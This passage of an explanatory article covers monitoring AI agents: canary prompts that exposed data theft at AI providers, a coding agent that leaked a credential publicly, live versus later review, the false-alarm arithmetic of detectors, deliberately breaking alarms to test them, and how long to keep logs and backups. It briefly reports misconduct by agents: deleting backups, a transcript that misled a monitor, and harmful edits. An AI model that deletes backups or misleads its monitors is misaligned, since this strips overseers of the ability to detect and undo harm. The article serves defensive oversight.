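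Other leaks didn't involve a break-in. Some sellers on a marketplace for AI services recorded the prompts that passed through their systems, and one person tried to log in with passwords from two of them. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, opened the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. These included about two-thirds of the prompts marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", settings meant to limit what a provider keeps.

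Dragos sells security software, so it benefits from concern about such thefts, but other companies have acted on its findings. OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests to many providers, removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 of the endpoints through which customers reach models. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), some of the 125 withdrawals were precautionary, and the company is adapting Dragos's tests to run continuously.

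### What a canary can and can't prove

Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so Dragos can trace any use of it to that prompt and to the model, forwarding service and privacy setting involved, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Identifying which company leaked the prompt is harder when several handled it. Of the about 2,000 routes Dragos traced, several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

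The canaries also don't show how an intruder got in. In the largest breach, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. This is plausible, but KBY Technologies points out that it isn't a confirmed cause.

The extent of the theft is uncertain too. Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests as well, because the providers processed them alongside the planted ones (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). That is a reasonable inference, but the canaries are direct evidence only of what happened to Dragos's own prompts.

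An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key, because security software may open links automatically. After OpenRouter's announcement, the AI company MiniMax said its security monitoring had recorded links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). MiniMax found no other disclosure to third parties in the requests it checked.

Another case provided much stronger evidence that people had seen a prompt's contents. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted the link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones had opened the link. Dragos had told the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had access to a stored copy.

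A canary reveals a theft only if the thief uses it. If a thief tests 5% of stolen keys at random, a single canary has a 5% chance of revealing the theft. With 50 canaries among the stolen keys, the chance rises to about 92%. Dragos's findings are therefore a minimum, and a provider that triggered no alerts isn't necessarily secure.

One theft that involved Dragos's canaries began with an agent's mistake. Together AI, which runs models for customers, had stored samples of their prompts for testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a coding agent put a credential for these samples into a public GitHub project. Together AI's *Security event* states that the affected prompts dated from June and July 2026.

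The company's automated scanning found the exposed credential, and the company reversed the change, but an outsider had already downloaded the samples. The outsider searched the samples for other credentials and tested the ones they found, including five of Dragos's canaries. The use of those canaries was evidence that somebody had taken the prompts.

### Live checks and later review

Canaries can easily miss an agent's rule breaches, so companies also need to examine what agents do. A live check assesses an action before it takes effect and can block it. A review after the run examines the transcript.

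Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that the need for live checks depends on the stakes, whether anyone can reverse the action, and what the agent's design lets it do. Sending money or confidential files is hard to undo, so even a next-day review may come too late. The wholesaler had eleven days between the agent's edit and the first wrong invoice, so a careful weekly review could have protected every customer.

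A live check assesses an action before anyone knows its result. A later reviewer has more evidence, such as a reply from a system that turns out to belong to a real company. But the transcript can mislead the reviewer, as it would probably have misled Anthropic's later monitor in the Mythos 5 incident. This is a good reason to use both live checks and later review.

False alarms are more disruptive in a live check because each one interrupts the agent's work. If a check had an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking each harmless action, it would interrupt about 87% of runs with 200 such actions at least once.

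### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million runs, and one in 100,000 is harmful. The company's detector catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

| Type of run | Number of runs | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Clean | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,089 |

Only about one flag in 1,100 is a real case. In general, the share of flags that are real is

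*pd*/(*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of runs that are harmful, *d* is the share of harmful runs that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of clean runs that it wrongly flags.

If a person needs five minutes to review each flag, finding the 90 real cases would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. Catching every harmful run would still yield only about one real case per 1,000 flags. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would help far more, yielding one real case per 12 flags.

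The ratio also depends on how common harmful runs are. In Anthropic's first large review, six of 141,006 security tests contained break-ins, about four times the rate assumed here. At that rate, the same detector would find one real case per 260 flags.

### How a second stage helps

A slower, more careful check of the flagged runs can remove most of the false alarms. If it confirmed 95% of the real cases and only 1% of the false ones, people would have about 1,090 runs to review instead of 100,089, and about one in 13 would be real.

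This is affordable because the second check examines only about 1% of the runs. If it costs 20 times as much per run as the first check, it adds about 20% to the total cost. Using it on every run instead of the first check would multiply the cost by 20. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts also used two stages.

The second stage also makes the company miss more harmful runs. The two stages together find about 86 of the 100, because the second stage rejects about four of the 90 that the first stage caught and can't recover the ten that the first stage missed.

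The benefit also shrinks if both checks make the same mistakes, for example because the same confident explanation in a transcript misleads them. If the second check confirmed 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, people would have to review about 20,000 runs, and only one in 235 would have been flagged correctly.

Spot checks are a poor way to find what the first stage misses. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged runs would have only about a 1% chance of including any of the ten missed cases. Planting runs known to be harmful, as in error seeding, is a much more practical way to measure the miss rate.

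### Testing alarms by breaking things

If a detector raises no alarms, there may be nothing wrong, or the detector may have stopped working. Wu found that 67 of the system's checks had been running no code for months. The program that ran the checks looked for each one's code in one field of a settings file, but these 67 had theirs in a field with a different name. The program found nothing to run, so no error occurred, and it recorded a pass each time.

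Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking the system. Whenever Wu adds a check, Wu introduces the fault it should catch, confirms that the check fails, and removes the fault. One new check kept passing with the fault in place, and investigating it led Wu to the other 67. The same practice exposed checks that searched for a piece of text and found it in their own code.

A working check can still produce a misleading report. In another of Wu's incidents, an audit reported that every rule held because its summary counted only results marked "fail" and left out checks that had crashed, which were marked "error".

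A good test therefore checks that the alarm reaches a person. During Wu's nine-hour outage, a quiet-hours setting silenced the alerts, so a daytime test might have passed. Wu now sends warnings about a broken message gateway through a separate channel, because a broken gateway can't deliver them.

Wu also tested the defences with 16 deliberate faults, ten based on past incidents and six on suspected gaps. The defences didn't catch all 16 on the first run, but they did after Wu added checks. This is weak evidence that they would catch unfamiliar faults, because Wu had used the same 16 to improve the checks.

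Repeating such a test weekly would limit how long an alarm could stay broken to about a week, at least for the kind of fault tested. Testers need to use a copy of the system or remove the fault promptly, so the test doesn't cause the harm the alarm is meant to detect.

### How long to keep logs

A log can help explain a harm only if it still exists when somebody discovers the harm. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days. Assume, as in the earlier calculation of recorded delays, that the chance of discovery is the same every day. The share of harms that somebody discovers while the log still exists is

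1 − e^(−*R*/*m*)

where *R* is the number of days for which the company keeps the log and *m* is the average time to detection.

| Days the company keeps the log | Share if the average delay is 50 days | Share if the average delay is 200 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 14% |
| 90 | 83% | 36% |
| 180 | 97% | 59% |
| 365 | Over 99% | 84% |

To cover 90% of harms, a company would have to keep its logs for about 2.3 times the average delay, or 15 months if the average is 200 days. Keeping them for the average delay would cover only 63%.

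Anthropic found its January incident after at least 182 days, so a 90-day retention limit would have deleted the transcript before anyone found it. Logs may need to go back further to explain a harm caused by an instruction planted in an agent's memory.

Keeping a log longer doesn't help if it never recorded the event. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, sometimes read files without the log recording it. A company could look for such gaps by asking an agent to read a file in several different ways and checking that the log records each read.

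### How long to keep backups

A backup made after an agent's mistake usually contains the mistake. The wholesaler found the shifted discounts on 9 June, 98 days after the edit. If it had kept only 30 daily backups, all of them would have contained the wrong discounts, and it would have had to reconstruct the right ones from other records, such as old invoices.

The wholesaler could keep 30 daily backups, 13 weekly ones and 12 monthly ones. That would mean storing 55 copies, compared with 365 if it kept every daily backup for a year. On 9 June, the oldest weekly copy would date from about 10 March, a week after the mistake. If the monthly copies date from the first of each month, the copy from 1 March would be clean.

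Restoring the whole list from 1 March would erase three months of legitimate changes, so the wholesaler would have to copy back only the discounts and then reapply any intentional changes to them. Old copies can also help date a mistake. With 98 daily copies, someone could find the day of the error in about seven checks by checking the middle copy and repeatedly halving the range.

Companies need to test backups as well as alarms. Wu's backup to an external drive failed for 60 days. A successful trial restore is much better evidence that a backup works than a report that it ran. Agents also shouldn't have permission to delete backups, as the one at PocketOS did.

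### The case against more monitoring

Partnership on AI reports that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and warns that poorly calibrated monitoring systems can overwhelm the people who use them. For an agent that only schedules meetings or summarises articles, full monitoring might cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

Monitoring can also intrude on privacy, because it may involve reading customers' and employees' messages. MiniMax's system recorded links from some requests marked for zero retention. MiniMax has since deleted the recorded links and turned the system off for the forwarding routes it identified. Opening links automatically can also cause harm, for example by using up a login link that works only once.

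Stored transcripts also give intruders something to steal. In November 2026, an intruder at the AI company NEAR AI took the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents, according to the company's *Security Incident Report* (2026). Logs also exposed two customers' access keys. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a breach at Fireworks AI exposed some conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking app.

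These risks are a reason to keep logs for less time, even though investigators may need older ones. One compromise is to remove credentials from transcripts, delete the full text after a few months, and keep a short record of each action for much longer. This record could list the time, the tool, the file and any outside address the agent contacted.

Even the short record can be sensitive, because attacks such as EchoLeak put the stolen data in the web address. The wholesaler could learn from the record that its agent had edited the price list on 3 March, but it would need an old copy of the list to find out which discounts had changed.
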